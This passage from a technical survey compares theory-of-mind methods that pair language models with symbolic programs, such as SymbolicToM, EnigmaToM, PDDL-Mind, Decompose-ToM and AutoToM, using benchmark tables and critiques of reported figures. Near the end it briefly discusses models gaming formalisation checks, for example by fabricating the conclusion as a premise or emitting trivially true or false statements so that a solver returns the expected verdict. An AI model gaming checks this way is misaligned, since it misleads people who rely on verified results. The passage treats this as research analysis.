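1. *Find contradictions.* A small classifier compares the sentence with the edges in G and flags "chocolate is in drawer".
2. *Add the result.* A language model states what is now true, "The chocolate is on the table", and another tool turns this into an edge.
3. *Find the witnesses.* These are all the people whom the new edge connects to, directly or through other edges. A path leads from the chocolate to the drawer, the room and Mary. John has left, so no path leads to him.
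4. *Delete the flagged edges.* This comes last because the old link to the drawer may be the only path from the new edge to the people in the room.

The program then updates every graph whose label contains only witnesses. B_Mary changes to "table". B_John, B_Mary,John and B_John,Mary all contain John's name, so they still have "drawer".

To answer "Where does Mary think John thinks the chocolate is?", the program picks out the names in order, selects the graph B_Mary,John and shortens the question to "Where is the chocolate?" Each edge in the graph comes with the sentence that produced it, and the language model receives those sentences instead of the graph. The model therefore answers an ordinary question about a version of the story in which Mary never moved the chocolate.

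Revising a belief is easy in this system. If John walks back in, the program copies everything in G that is connected to the room into his graph and deletes whatever is out of date. He then believes the chocolate is on the table, without the collapse that a plain DEL announcement would cause. But if Mary had put the chocolate in a closed cupboard, he would learn that location too, even though he couldn't see inside, because the cupboard is also connected to the room.

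### SymbolicToM on ToMi and altered stories

On ToMi, SymbolicToM raised GPT-3 Davinci's average accuracy across question types by 38 points to 92%. It raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on second-order false-belief questions by 78 points. A smaller GPT-3 model that Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned on 6,000 ToMi examples reached 98.5%.

The researchers wrote three new kinds of story using ToMi's sentence types to test whether the fine-tuned model had only learned ToMi's story patterns.

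| Story | GPT-4 alone (%) | GPT-4 with SymbolicToM (%) | Fine-tuned GPT-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two false-belief episodes in two rooms | 58 | 100 | 51 |
| Three people who act or leave in turn | 62 | 100 | 68 |
| Several moves among four containers | 97 | 100 | 32 |

The fine-tuned model had evidently learned the patterns. SymbolicToM had no training on ToMi and improved almost every model, although Flan-T5-XL fell from 86% to 76% on the two-room stories. GPT-3.5 rose from 0% to 100% on the stories with three people, but this overstates the improvement because without SymbolicToM it had mostly refused to answer.

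GPT-4's accuracy on third-order questions about those stories also rose from 26% to 100% with graphs only two levels deep, so the third level can't have mattered much. Six of the eight questions about each story have the same answer, because everyone saw the same person leave.

All these stories are unusually easy for the program to process. ToMi often doesn't specify which room a container is in, so readers fill the gap with common sense. In a small study by Sclar and colleagues, 80% of people gave the official answer when someone moved a hat to a box, but only 20% did when someone moved an apple to a pantry, probably because they assumed the pantry was in the kitchen. The researchers therefore added sentences that place each container in a room. These sentences make the test fairer, but they also supply the edges the program needs to find witnesses.

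SymbolicToM was also tested on sentences reworded by GPT-3, in which people might "tiptoe" or "slither" into a room. The classifier and the extraction tool made more mistakes on these sentences, and accuracy fell substantially, but SymbolicToM still improved the models' answers to belief questions by a wide margin.

### EnigmaToM and its store of entity states

SymbolicToM may need a great many graphs. With m characters and questions up to order k, the worst case is:

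Σ_{i=1}^{k} m! / (m − i)!

For five characters and fourth-order questions, this gives 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 = 205 graphs. *EnigmaToM* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) needs only six graphs, one for where each event really happened and one for each character.

The store, Enigma, is a language model. After each event, the system queries it for the state of the important people and objects, such as where John is now. One version of Enigma is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 25,600 human-annotated state changes from WikiHow articles. The other is a general-purpose model prompted for the task.

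EnigmaToM uses the states in two ways. *Masking* removes the events that a character couldn't perceive. For "Where does Mary think John thinks the chocolate is?", the program removes the events Mary missed and then those John missed. The model then answers a simpler question from the remaining events, which no longer include the move. *Knowledge injection* adds the states of objects to the text.

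The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy with both parts and with each part alone. The column for both parts shows the better version of Enigma on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o alone (%) | Both parts (%) | Masking only (%) | Injection only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 76.7 | 84.7 | 81.1 | 67.4 |
| Hi-ToM | 52.1 | 73.3 | 75.1 | 44.2 |
| FANToM | 47.6 | 55.3 | 53.9 | 47.0 |

Masking accounts for most of the gain. On Hi-ToM, GPT-4o did better without the injected states, and with only those states it did worse than with no help. The states were more useful on FANToM, where Xu and colleagues say they condense long conversations.

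Many of the stored states were wrong. Xu and colleagues checked a sample and found that the text supported 80.7% of entries from the trained 8-billion-parameter store on ToMi and 77.3% on FANToM. A 70-billion-parameter store reached 86.0% on ToMi but only 70.0% on FANToM, where its entries were more than three times as long and included more invented detail.

### Leaving the bookkeeping to the model

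A language model can also write and maintain the belief entries itself, without a separate program. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, turned SymbolicToM into a prompt of this kind and tested it on three open models. It was the best prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, raising its accuracy from 41.4% to 47.5% on Hi-ToM and from 42.5% to 48.8% on OpenToM, a benchmark with longer false-belief stories. Other prompts worked better for the other two models. Llama improved much more when it was shown up to four answered questions from the same group of stories, reaching 60.3% on Hi-ToM and 56.4% on OpenToM.

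A stronger model gains more from such prompts. *Agentic-ToM* (Sarangi, Talele and Salam, 2025) lets the model call "cognitive tools", which are just instructions, such as to retell the story with only what John would know. On fourth-order Hi-ToM questions, GPT-4o scored 42.5% with chain of thought and 68.3% with the tools. Its average with the tools over the first four orders was 73.2%, almost the same as EnigmaToM's score with GPT-4o, although the two groups sampled different questions. GPT-4o-mini gained less and reached only 37.6% on the fourth order.

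As with HopTrace, a program that keeps the records seems to help weaker models most. The tools also use a lot of computation, because the model rereads and rewrites the story for each point of view.

### Secret observers and wrong entries

SymbolicToM and EnigmaToM share a limit that Bolander's version of the chocolate task shows. In this version, John secretly watches the move through a window. Mary thinks John thinks the chocolate is in the drawer, but John thinks Mary thinks it is on the table.

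Neither system can give both answers. SymbolicToM updates a graph if everyone in its label witnessed the event, regardless of the order of the names, so B_Mary,John and B_John,Mary always have the same content. Masking in EnigmaToM has the same effect, because removing the events Mary missed and then those John missed leaves the same list as removing them in the opposite order. If the program counts John as a witness, both systems answer "table" to both questions, and if it doesn't, both answer "drawer". DEL can represent the difference, and HopTrace can store it because its records include who knew that someone else was watching.

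The three stores also differ in how far an early mistake spreads:

- *In the working memory for rules*, a wrong fact can satisfy the conditions of a rule and produce more wrong facts in each round, as the error about Harold did. A missing fact usually just stops the derivation, and chain of thought takes over.
- *In SymbolicToM*, a wrong location lasts until a later sentence contradicts it. Missing someone's exit is worse. If the program overlooks that John left, it treats him as a witness to everything that happens in the room afterwards, and every graph with his name in its label may go wrong.
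- *In EnigmaToM*, the system asks for John's location again after each event, so one wrong location need not affect the next. But it can remove an event from John's list by mistake, and from the list for every nested question that includes him.

A wrong entry doesn't always change the answer. If Enigma's errors on ToMi were independent, ten entries would all be right only about 12% of the time, yet EnigmaToM answered roughly 80% of the questions correctly. *OmniToM* (2026) tests the entries directly by having models write out all the relevant beliefs in a story. In its example, a model correctly states what Bob believes about a ball but is wrong about what he thinks Alice believes.

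### Belief states for long-running agents

An AI agent working through a long task has a related problem. It takes many actions that may each change something, so its log fills up with outdated observations. Work from 2026 gives such agents an explicit belief state, a record of the current situation. This record covers only the agent's own beliefs about its surroundings, so it involves no nested beliefs.

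*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called PoS. Its belief state lists the relevant objects, their conditions and their relations, with a confidence level and any supporting evidence for each entry. It also lists what the agent still has to find out and do. After each action, the agent drafts an update, and a checker looks for entries that contradict each other, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, or that contradict what the agent has observed. The agent revises the draft before it becomes the new belief state. The kinship memory lacked such a check, although in PoS the agent that made the mistake also decides how to respond to the warning.

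A consistent belief state doesn't prevent an agent from going round in circles, which Luo and colleagues call "belief trapping". PoS looks for it with a health score over the last few updates:

H = 1 − max_X [ P_X × max(S, R) ]

X is the type of open item, either things to find out or things to do. P_X is the share of those items that have stayed open throughout, S is the share of updates without progress, and R measures how often the relevant part of the belief state repeats itself. Suppose an agent's only open item is to find a clean mug, so P_X is 1. If four of the last five updates brought no progress, S is 0.8. With R at 0.5, the health score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. When the score falls to a set threshold, PoS restricts the next action, for example by ruling out a step that keeps leading back to the same state.

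Luo and colleagues tested PoS with three language models on four benchmarks, two about carrying out tasks and two about diagnosis. PoS had the best overall score with every model on every benchmark. Its largest gains over the strongest alternative were 22.68% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and 37.89% on the diagnosis benchmark RCA-100. These gains are relative, so a 22.68% gain over a score of 50% would give about 61%.

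Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, use probabilities instead of written entries. Their program assigns a probability b(s) to every possible state s of the world. After an action a and an observation o, it updates them in two steps:

- *Prediction:* b̄(s′) = Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)
- *Correction:* b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) b̄(s′) / Σ_{s″} Z(o | s″, a) b̄(s″)

T is the probability that the world changes from s to s′, and Z is the probability of the observation if the world is in state s′. Suppose an agent leaves, certain that the chocolate is in the drawer, and there is a 20% chance that someone then moves it to the table. The prediction step gives 80% for the drawer and 20% for the table. Someone who is right 75% of the time now reports that the chocolate is on the table. The correction step raises the probability that it is there to 0.75 × 0.2 / (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8),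 or about 43%.

Without the prediction step, the table would have started at zero, and no report could have raised it. The agent would be like John in a plain DEL model, who can't reconsider a world he has excluded. Chattopadhayay and Halder mention that an earlier version of their algorithm left out the prediction step by mistake.

They tested the engine on a standard puzzle about a tiger behind one of two doors and on a simulated cyberattack, and report that it improved the agent's results, the accuracy of its probabilities and the consistency of its decisions. They also prove that these probabilities contain everything an ideal planner would need from the past, but a language model may still choose badly with them. Someone also has to list every possible state and supply T and Z, which is feasible for two doors but much harder for an office or a hospital.

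The proof applies only if the model never sees the raw log. With the log hidden, past events can influence the model's choice only through the stored probabilities. An agent that can also read the log may ignore its belief state.

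## Tracking the world in a program and leaving belief inference to the model

In SymbolicToM, the program works out what John believes, and the language model only has to read the result. PDDL-Mind, by Yi and colleagues, gives the program less to do. The program records where people and things are and what each person has seen or heard, and the model infers beliefs and goals from that record.

Yi and colleagues designed the system to find out why models fail on long stories. A model may misread the events, lose track of the resulting situation, or reason badly about what people believe. If most errors disappear when a program does the tracking, poor tracking probably caused them.

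### How PDDL-Mind works

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a standard language for describing actions to planning programs. A *domain* lists the kinds of things that exist, the facts that can be true of them and the actions that change those facts. Yi and colleagues wrote one small domain by hand and used it for MMToM-QA, MuMa-ToM and FANToM. It has four kinds of things (people, places, objects and utterances) and seven actions: move, open, close, grab, drop, tell and hear. (The main text of the paper has "ask" in place of "hear", but the printed domain doesn't contain "ask".)

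Each action can have preconditions and effects. For example, a person can open a container only if both are at the same location. The effects are that the container is open and that the person has seen every object inside it.

The system handles a story in four steps:

1. *Describe the start.* The model writes down who and what is in the story and where everything is.
2. *List the actions.* In a second call, the model turns the story into a sequence such as (open Karen fridge kitchen), (close Karen fridge kitchen).
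3. *Run them.* The program checks each action's preconditions. If they hold, it applies the effects. If they don't, it skips the action and leaves the state as it was.
4. *Answer.* In a third call, the model receives the resulting state trace and the question, and answers by chain of thought.

After each action, the trace lists only the objects in the house that the character has seen so far and the utterances they have heard. After Karen opens the fridge, her list includes two dish bowls and a bottle of wine. After she opens the microwave, it also includes a salmon, a condiment bottle and a bag of chips.

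### Results

Yi and colleagues also tested two reduced versions. In one, the model gets the list of actions but no states. In the other, it has to write the PDDL domain itself.

| Model and method | MMToM-QA (%) | MuMa-ToM (%) | FANToM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 61.4 | 41.8 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o, model writes the domain | 74.9 | 78.9 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4o, actions without states | 77.4 | 79.6 | 74.7 |
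| GPT-4o, full PDDL-Mind | 88.3 | 88.8 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, chain of thought | 69.4 | 58.6 | 40.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, full PDDL-Mind | 90.9 | 88.6 | 79.3 |
| People | 82.5 | 93.5 | 87.5 |

The paper gives two figures for GPT-4o on FANToM, 80.0% in one table and 78.5% in another. It describes the 80.0% as an average over two types of question, but GPT-4o scored 72.9% and 76.6% on those types, and no average of them can reach 80%. The 78.5% also covers a third type and is probably the safer figure.

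Most of GPT-4o's improvement came from turning the story into a list of actions. On MuMa-ToM, this accounted for about 38 of the 47 points gained over chain of thought, and the verified states added the other nine. On MMToM-QA, the action list added 16 points and the verified states added 11.

On MMToM-QA, nearly all the improvement was on questions about goals, where GPT-4o rose from 43.5% to 85.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 51.5% to 89.0%. Each question has two options, so both models had been doing no better than guessing on goals. A list of what Karen has seen makes it much easier to notice that she passed something over. On belief questions, GPT-4o rose from 85.3% to 91.0%, while Claude fell from 93.3% to 92.7%.

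Yi and colleagues also compared PDDL-Mind with DWM, in which a language model itself tracks the changing world. With GPT-4o, DWM scored 36.0% on MMToM-QA, far below plain chain of thought. With Claude on MuMa-ToM, DWM came much closer to PDDL-Mind, scoring 86.1% against 88.6%, and did slightly better than PDDL-Mind on the belief questions.

### The errors that remain

Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of GPT-4o's failures with the full system, half from MMToM-QA and half from MuMa-ToM. In 27 of them, as mentioned earlier, the model reasoned badly from a correct trace, and in the other 13 the trace was wrong or incomplete. Since the system gets about 12% of these questions wrong, they estimate that perfect traces would still leave an error rate of about 8%. They didn't inspect any failures on FANToM, where the error rate is higher.

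In one of the reasoning errors, the model had to decide whether Karen was more likely to be looking for a bag of chips or a remote control. It noted that she had seen the chips and left them, which suggested that she wanted something else. It still chose the chips, because she hadn't looked anywhere that suggested a remote control.

In one of the 13 trace errors, the model recorded the kitchen cabinet as a location, so it wrote the first step of David, the man in the story, as a move from the kitchen to the cabinet. The program accepted that move and rejected everything after it. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the preconditions of "open". But the printed domain allows a person to open a location, so the precondition that failed was probably David's position, because in the program he had left the kitchen.

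The model made a similar mistake with Karen, writing that she moved from the kitchen to the fridge. But in this case it had declared the fridge an object, so the program rejected the move, kept her in the kitchen and processed the rest correctly. Checking preconditions therefore repaired this bad translation, although it made the other one worse.

### Do the benchmarks mostly test tracking?

Yi and colleagues conclude that models fail these benchmarks mainly because they parse and track events unreliably, and much less because they reason badly about beliefs. The size of the improvement supports this conclusion, but the conclusion also assumes that the program only tracks the world, and the "seen" and "heard" facts go beyond tracking the world.

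Suppose John sees the chocolate in the kitchen and goes out to the garden, and Mary then carries the chocolate to the living room. The program has recorded that John saw the chocolate in the kitchen. None of the seven actions deletes a "seen" fact, so this one remains after Mary moves the chocolate, and the program adds no new one for John because he wasn't there. To answer "Where does John think the chocolate is?", the model only has to find the last place he saw it. The program has already done the difficult part of a false-belief task, which is working out that John missed the move.

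The "heard" facts help even more on FANToM. When someone speaks, the program records that everyone present has heard it. That record nearly gives the answers to the benchmark's questions about who has a piece of information and who could answer a given question. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 72.9% on the first type and from 25.9% to 76.6% on the second. If the overall average weights the three question types equally, its accuracy on the third, about what someone believes, rose only from about 83% to 86%. The same calculation for Claude gives a much larger rise, from 68% to 91%.

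The program doesn't do all the belief reasoning. If John comes back and finds the chocolate gone from the kitchen, the trace doesn't record its absence, and the old sighting is still on his list. The domain also can't record that Mary knows what John has seen, so the model has to work out nested beliefs itself. A fairer test of the conclusion, which Yi and colleagues don't report, would give the model the positions of people and objects after each event but leave out "seen" and "heard".

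They acknowledge that the gains may partly reflect how well their domain fits the benchmarks, and they encourage others to try different domains. *OmniToM* raises a similar concern that final-answer scores in general may reflect the structure around a task more than robust tracking of mental states.

### Perspective-taking by the model

If the hard part is deciding what each character knows, a language model could be told to do that first. SimToM, which Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Think Twice*, uses two prompts. In response to the first, the model identifies the events in the story that a character knows about. The second prompt contains only those events and the question to be answered. The idea comes from simulation theory, the theory that people understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's position.

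Wilf and colleagues tested SimToM on models that are now obsolete. On ToMi's false-belief questions, GPT-3.5 scored 67.3% when answering directly, 34.0% with chain of thought and 81.0% with SimToM. Combining SimToM's two prompts into one lowered its score to 58.8%, and the model often went back to describing the real situation instead of the character's view of it.

In the most informative test, four human annotators did the first step. Without seeing the questions, they picked out the events each character knew about. Given their selections, GPT-3.5 got 96% of the false-belief questions right on both ToMi and BigToM. Even a weak model could answer once someone else had worked out what the character knew. This fits the results for PDDL-Mind, whose program does much the same job as the annotators with its "seen" and "heard" facts.

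SimToM has no special treatment for nested beliefs. Sarangi, Elgarf and Salam (2025), in *Decompose-ToM*, apply the filter once for each person named in the question. For "Where does Mary think John thinks the chocolate is?", the procedure is as follows:

1. The model identifies Mary as the first person and shortens the question to "Where does John think the chocolate is?"
2. It goes through the story one statement at a time and decides whether Mary knows each one. To help, it keeps a short note of who and what is in each room.
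3. It repeats both steps for John, using only the statements that Mary knows.
4. The question is now simply "Where is the chocolate?", and the model answers it from what remains.

The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on Hi-ToM with each method.

| Order of belief | Chain of thought (%) | SimToM (%) | Decompose-ToM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 74.2 | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| Second | 53.3 | 55.0 | 86.7 |
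| Third | 45.0 | 48.3 | 87.5 |
| Fourth | 42.5 | 43.3 | 83.3 |

First-order questions were the hardest for Decompose-ToM. Sarangi and colleagues suggest this is because each round of filtering removes distracting text from the story, and first-order questions get only one round. The method also depends on a capable model. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it gave almost no improvement over SimToM on Hi-ToM.

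On FANToM's belief questions, GPT-4o with Decompose-ToM scored 88.4% for short conversations and 86.2% for long ones. SimToM did about as well, at 90.4% and 84.7%. These scores are close to the 86% that Yi and colleagues' figures imply for PDDL-Mind, although the questions may have differed. So it isn't clear that GPT-4o needed a program to answer questions about beliefs in conversations.

Decompose-ToM takes more computation than PDDL-Mind. It calls the model at least once for each person at every statement, so a second-order question about a 20-sentence story could take 40 calls or more, while PDDL-Mind needs three. It also processes the story strictly in order, so if a story mentions late on that Anna had been in the room all along, the method doesn't go back and add what she saw.

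RecToM, by Lei and colleagues, divides the work between a language model and code. The model turns the story into events and decides which of them each character could observe. To work out what Mary thinks John believes, it builds Mary's version of the story, then uses that to build her idea of John's version. When a character is absent, RecToM keeps their beliefs unchanged until they learn something new. Code applies lasting changes, such as a moved object, by fixed rules. Lei and colleagues prove that the resulting beliefs obey KD45, the usual logic of belief.

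Because Decompose-ToM and RecToM both build John's perspective from Mary's, they should be able to handle the story in which John secretly watches the move through a window. Mary doesn't know that he is watching, so in her version of the story he still thinks the chocolate is in the drawer. John's own version includes Mary moving the chocolate. The two second-order questions therefore have different answers, but SymbolicToM and EnigmaToM can't answer them differently.

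Two results from Lei and colleagues bear on the claim about tracking. Having the model apply the updates instead of the code lowered scores by at most 1.5 points, as mentioned earlier. Removing the states altogether and keeping only the events each character had observed lowered scores by 4.3 to 11.3 points on Hi-ToM and by 2.5 to 5.3 on FANToM. Writing the state down after each event clearly helps, but for these newer models it hardly matters whether a program or the model does the updating. Because the reduced version of PDDL-Mind had no states at all, we can't use its lower scores to separate the benefit of having states from the benefit of having a program compute them.

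Across four models, RecToM scored between 86.1% and 97.5% on FANToM's belief questions and beat chain of thought with each one. Many of its remaining errors involve partial exposure, where someone hears only the end of a conversation but the model assumes they heard all of it. RecToM also depends on each benchmark's task description for rules about who can observe what. On Hi-ToM, for example, everyone notices when anyone enters or leaves a room. With GPT-5.4, RecToM used about 6,600 tokens per Hi-ToM question, compared with 600 for chain of thought.

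### When the story leaves a belief uncertain

All these methods have to decide whether John saw the move, but many stories don't make clear what a character saw. Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on 30 questions about real-life situations, where the model had to infer a person's thoughts, not only remove the events that person didn't know about. One question was about a blogger whose romantic interest hadn't replied to a message. GPT-3.5 picked up a passing mention of studying and correctly inferred that the person might be busy with schoolwork. In other cases it made up a perspective with no basis in the text.

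*Bayesian inverse planning* is a more systematic way to infer what someone thinks. It assumes that people act more or less sensibly given what they believe and want, and works backwards from their actions. It starts with a probability for each combination of belief and goal, multiplies each one by the probability of the observed action under that combination, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

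Suppose the door was open when Mary moved the chocolate from the drawer to the table, and there is an even chance that John saw her. He comes back and walks to the drawer. Before he did, we thought he was equally likely to want the chocolate or a spoon, which is in the drawer. If he wants something and believes it is in the drawer, there is a 90% chance that he goes there. If he wants the chocolate and believes it is on the table, there is a 10% chance that he goes to the drawer.

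| John thinks the chocolate is | John wants | Before | Chance that he walks to the drawer | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the drawer | Chocolate | 25% | 90% | 0.225 | 32% |
| On the table | Chocolate | 25% | 10% | 0.025 | 4% |
| In the drawer | A spoon | 25% | 90% | 0.225 | 32% |
| On the table | A spoon | 25% | 90% | 0.225 | 32% |

The products add up to 0.7, and dividing each by 0.7 gives the last column. The probability that John thinks the chocolate is in the drawer rises from 50% to 64%. The probability that he wants the chocolate falls from 50% to 36%, because going to the drawer makes sense if he wants a spoon, whatever he believes about the chocolate. If we had known from the start that he wanted the chocolate, the same step would have raised the probability that he thinks it is in the drawer to 90%.

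A model in dynamic epistemic logic could represent that John may or may not have seen the move, but not how likely each case is. PDDL-Mind has to record either that he saw it or that he didn't.

### Having a language model supply the probabilities

Traditionally, researchers had to write the possible beliefs and goals, and how they lead to actions, by hand for each type of story. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, have a language model do this. It proposes which mental states matter, suggests a few possible values for each, and estimates the probabilities, which the system then combines. For a belief b at time t, given the state of the world s and the action a, the calculation is:

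P(b_t | s_t, a_t) ∝ Σ P(a_t | b_t, g) · P(b_t | b_{t−1}, o_t) · P(o_t | s_t) · P(b_{t−1}) · P(g)

The sum runs over every earlier belief b_{t−1}, observation o_t and goal g. In the example, P(a_t | b_t, g) is the chance that John walks to the drawer, and P(g) is 50% for each goal. The three factors in the middle cover what he believed earlier, whether he saw the move, and how seeing it would change his belief. Together they give each belief a probability of 50%.

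AutoToM starts with a simple set of variables and the latest moment in the story. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds a variable, such as the person's goal, or looks at earlier events. It scores each version as:

U = −H − α|M|

H is the entropy of the answer, which is highest when all the options are equally likely. |M| is the number of mental variables, and α sets the penalty for each one. The score rewards confidence, which isn't the same as accuracy. If a story leaves John's belief open, the answer should be uncertain, but AutoToM will keep looking for a version of its model that makes the answer more certain.

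The result is only as accurate as the estimates. If John certainly wants the chocolate, changing the 10% estimate to 30% lowers the result from 90% to 75%, and nothing in the calculation shows which estimate is better.

Yi and colleagues list AutoToM at 83.0% on MMToM-QA and 81.4% on MuMa-ToM, five and seven points below PDDL-Mind with GPT-4o. On Hi-ToM, Lei and colleagues found that AutoToM did slightly worse than chain of thought, scoring 73.8% against 77.8% with GPT-5.4 and 88.0% against 90.5% with Qwen3.5. They attribute most of the errors to events in which characters tell each other things. Hi-ToM also has exact rules for who knows what, which leaves little uncertainty for probabilities to represent.

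*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser version called thought-tracing. The model writes four guesses about what a character is thinking and revises them as the story goes on. After each action, it rates how likely the action would be under each guess, using six options from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The system turns these ratings into weights. If a few guesses have most of the weight, it copies those and drops the others. The model then summarises the guesses at each point and answers with the summaries in its context.

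With GPT-4o, thought-tracing plus chain of thought scored 69.0% on MMToM-QA, compared with 56.0% for chain of thought alone. It scored 93.1% on belief questions but 42.9% on goal questions, about half of PDDL-Mind's score with the same model. The two methods were tested on different versions of the benchmark, because Kim and colleagues replaced the names of rooms and objects with letters to stop the model from relying on where things usually are.

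Yi and colleagues compare thought-tracing's 54.7% on FANToM with PDDL-Mind's 80.0%, but the 54.7% is the strict "All" score, which counts whole conversations, while the 80.0% is an average over single questions. A system that gets 80% of single questions right could easily have an "All" score below 54.7%.

### Having a program do the inference

The numbers in AutoToM and thought-tracing come from a language model's judgment of how people behave. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a program for that judgment too. In its system, LIRAS, a language model takes a description of a situation and images of someone moving around a grid. Like PDDL-Mind, it writes a PDDL description of the world, but it writes the domain itself and adds a description of the person's possible beliefs, goals and costs. A planning program then estimates how useful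 each action would be to someone with a given belief and goal. The probability of an action is proportional to e raised to that estimate, so the modeled person usually, but not always, takes the most useful action. LIRAS then uses Bayesian inference to infer the person's mental states from their actions.

Ying and colleagues compared the results with human participants' judgments, since these questions have no single right answer. In one task, a student walks around a campus looking for lunch but can't see every food truck, and the participants judged what the student believed and wanted. LIRAS's estimates of the student's beliefs correlated at 0.80 with the participants', where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the language model wrote the same formal descriptions but made the estimates itself, the correlation fell to 0.03. Formalising the problem wasn't enough, just as LINC's models gained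 nothing from writing formulas that no prover ran.

That test used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small and now outdated language model. OpenAI's stronger o3 model reached 0.52 on the same question without any formal description. In a second task, about how hard different terrain is to cross, o3 did slightly better than LIRAS (0.80 against 0.75). As with the solvers for rule problems, a stronger model seems to need the program less.

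LIRAS was most convincing when a sentence in the instructions changed the rules. In one puzzle, a player collects keys to unlock doors and reach one of four gems. If each key opens only one door, the player's route suggests gem B, and participants and LIRAS rated it most likely. If keys are reusable, the same route fits gem A equally well. Participants and LIRAS changed their ratings accordingly, while the other models generally still favored gem B.

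These tasks are much tidier than a story about people in a kitchen. LIRAS reads its images one grid square at a time, and Ying and colleagues had to resample the model's code until it ran. The instructions also have to list every action the person can take and any limits on those actions, such as not being able to walk through buildings, whereas a human reader of the chocolate story knows without being told that John can open a drawer.

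## Checking the translation and counting fallback answers

Asking the language model for new code until the code runs, as LIRAS does, doesn't ensure that the code describes the right story.

### Errors that a solver reports and errors that it doesn't

Suppose the question is "Where does Mary think John thinks the chocolate is?" The translation can go wrong in three ways:

- *It doesn't run.* The model writes a query about "Jon", but the formalisation declares only John and Mary. The solver stops with an error message.
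- *It runs and gives a wrong answer.* In Bolander's version of the story, John secretly watches the move through a window. The model swaps the names and asks what John thinks Mary thinks. The solver returns "table", but the right answer is "drawer".
- *It runs and gives the right answer by luck.* The model makes the same swap in the simple story, where John sees nothing. Both second-order questions have the answer "drawer", so the mistake doesn't show.

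The solver reports only the undeclared name. Comparing the answers with a key also catches the wrong "table", but someone has to compare the formalisation with the text to discover that "drawer" was right only by luck. *FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for translating mathematical reasoning, includes the extreme case of a system that translates nothing but always gives the right verdict, because it writes 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every invalid one.

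Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, sort translation errors into four groups, and all of them can occur in the chocolate story:

- *Mistranslation* gets a statement wrong, for example by swapping names, dropping a "not" or reversing an "if".
- *Omission* leaves something out, such as John's exit.
- *Fabrication* adds something that isn't in the text, such as that John saw the move. The most blatant form adds the conclusion itself as a premise.
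- *Contradiction* makes the premises inconsistent, for example by putting the chocolate only in the drawer and only on the table at the same moment. A prover can then prove anything.

A formalisation with any of these errors can still run. A solver can test the premises for contradictions if the system is set up to do so, but it can't find the other three errors without access to the story.

### What the execution rate of ToM-LM means

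The execution rate is the share of problems for which the formalisation runs, whether or not it is correct. In ToM-LM, code that doesn't run counts as a wrong answer. The percentages that Tang and Belle report for their 200 MindGames puzzles convert to these counts:

| | Ran | Ran and right | Ran and wrong | Didn't run | Accuracy when the code ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 156 (78%) | 98 | 58 | 44 | 63% |
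| With fine-tuning | 189 (94.5%) | 182 | 7 | 11 | 96% |

Without fine-tuning, more than half of the wrong answers came from code that ran. The 63% is also less impressive than it looks, because half of the 200 puzzles have the answer "true" and this version of the system tended to answer "true". If all 100 of those puzzles were among the 156 that ran, a solver that always returned "true" would have scored 64% on those 156.

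Fine-tuning removed 33 cases where the code failed to run and 51 where it ran but gave a wrong answer, so most of the errors it removed were ones the solver hadn't reported.

Even the 96% is a share of right answers rather than correct translations. Each puzzle has only two possible answers, so a bad translation will often give the right one by chance. If half of the bad translations did so, the seven wrong answers would imply about seven more bad translations, and 175 of the 189 translations (93%) would be correct. Without fine-tuning, the same assumption leaves only 40 of the 156 translations correct. A program could check the translations directly against the code in MindGames, but Tang and Belle compare only the final answers.

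### Answers that came from the fallback

When the symbolic route fails, many systems use a fallback, usually chain of thought, whose answers count towards the system's score.

Wang and colleagues' external memory for rules works this way. Their execution rate is the share of problems solved without the fallback, so a failure can mean that the code was invalid, that the memory lacks a fact, or that the system reached its limit on how many rules to apply. The counts below are calculated from their percentages for GPT-4.

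| Benchmark | Problems | Memory answered | Of these, right | Fallback answered | Of these, right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR | 235 | 162 (68.9%) | 162 (100%) | 73 | 55 (75%) | 92.3% |
| ProofWriter | 300 | 201 (67.0%) | 172 (85.6%) | 99 | 60 (61%) | 77.3% |
| AR-LSAT | 80 | 45 (56.3%) | 42 (93.3%) | 35 | 14 (40%) | 70.0% |

On three of the four benchmarks, the fallback supplied about a quarter of the right answers: 55 of 217 on CLUTRR, 60 of 232 on ProofWriter and 14 of 56 on AR-LSAT. On the fourth, Boxes, the system never used it. The 92.3% accuracy on CLUTRR therefore includes fallback answers, and the memory solved 68.9% of the problems.

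The full system still outperformed chain of thought alone, getting 217 CLUTRR problems right compared with 197. It also used chain of thought on the 73 fallback problems, so the 20 extra right answers presumably came from the problems that the memory handled. But the fallback undermines the description of the answers as symbolic, because 55 of the 217 right answers had no symbolic derivation. For the other 162, a program chose the rules but GPT-4 drew every conclusion, so even those lack the guarantee that a theorem prover gives.

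Weaker models rely on the fallback more. With GPT-3.5, the memory answered only 10 of the 80 AR-LSAT problems and got seven right, so 21 of the system's 28 right answers came from the chain-of-thought fallback. At least one of the published GPT-3.5 figures for ProofWriter is probably wrong, because they imply that the fallback got only one of 97 problems right, although chain of thought alone scored about 50% on the full set.

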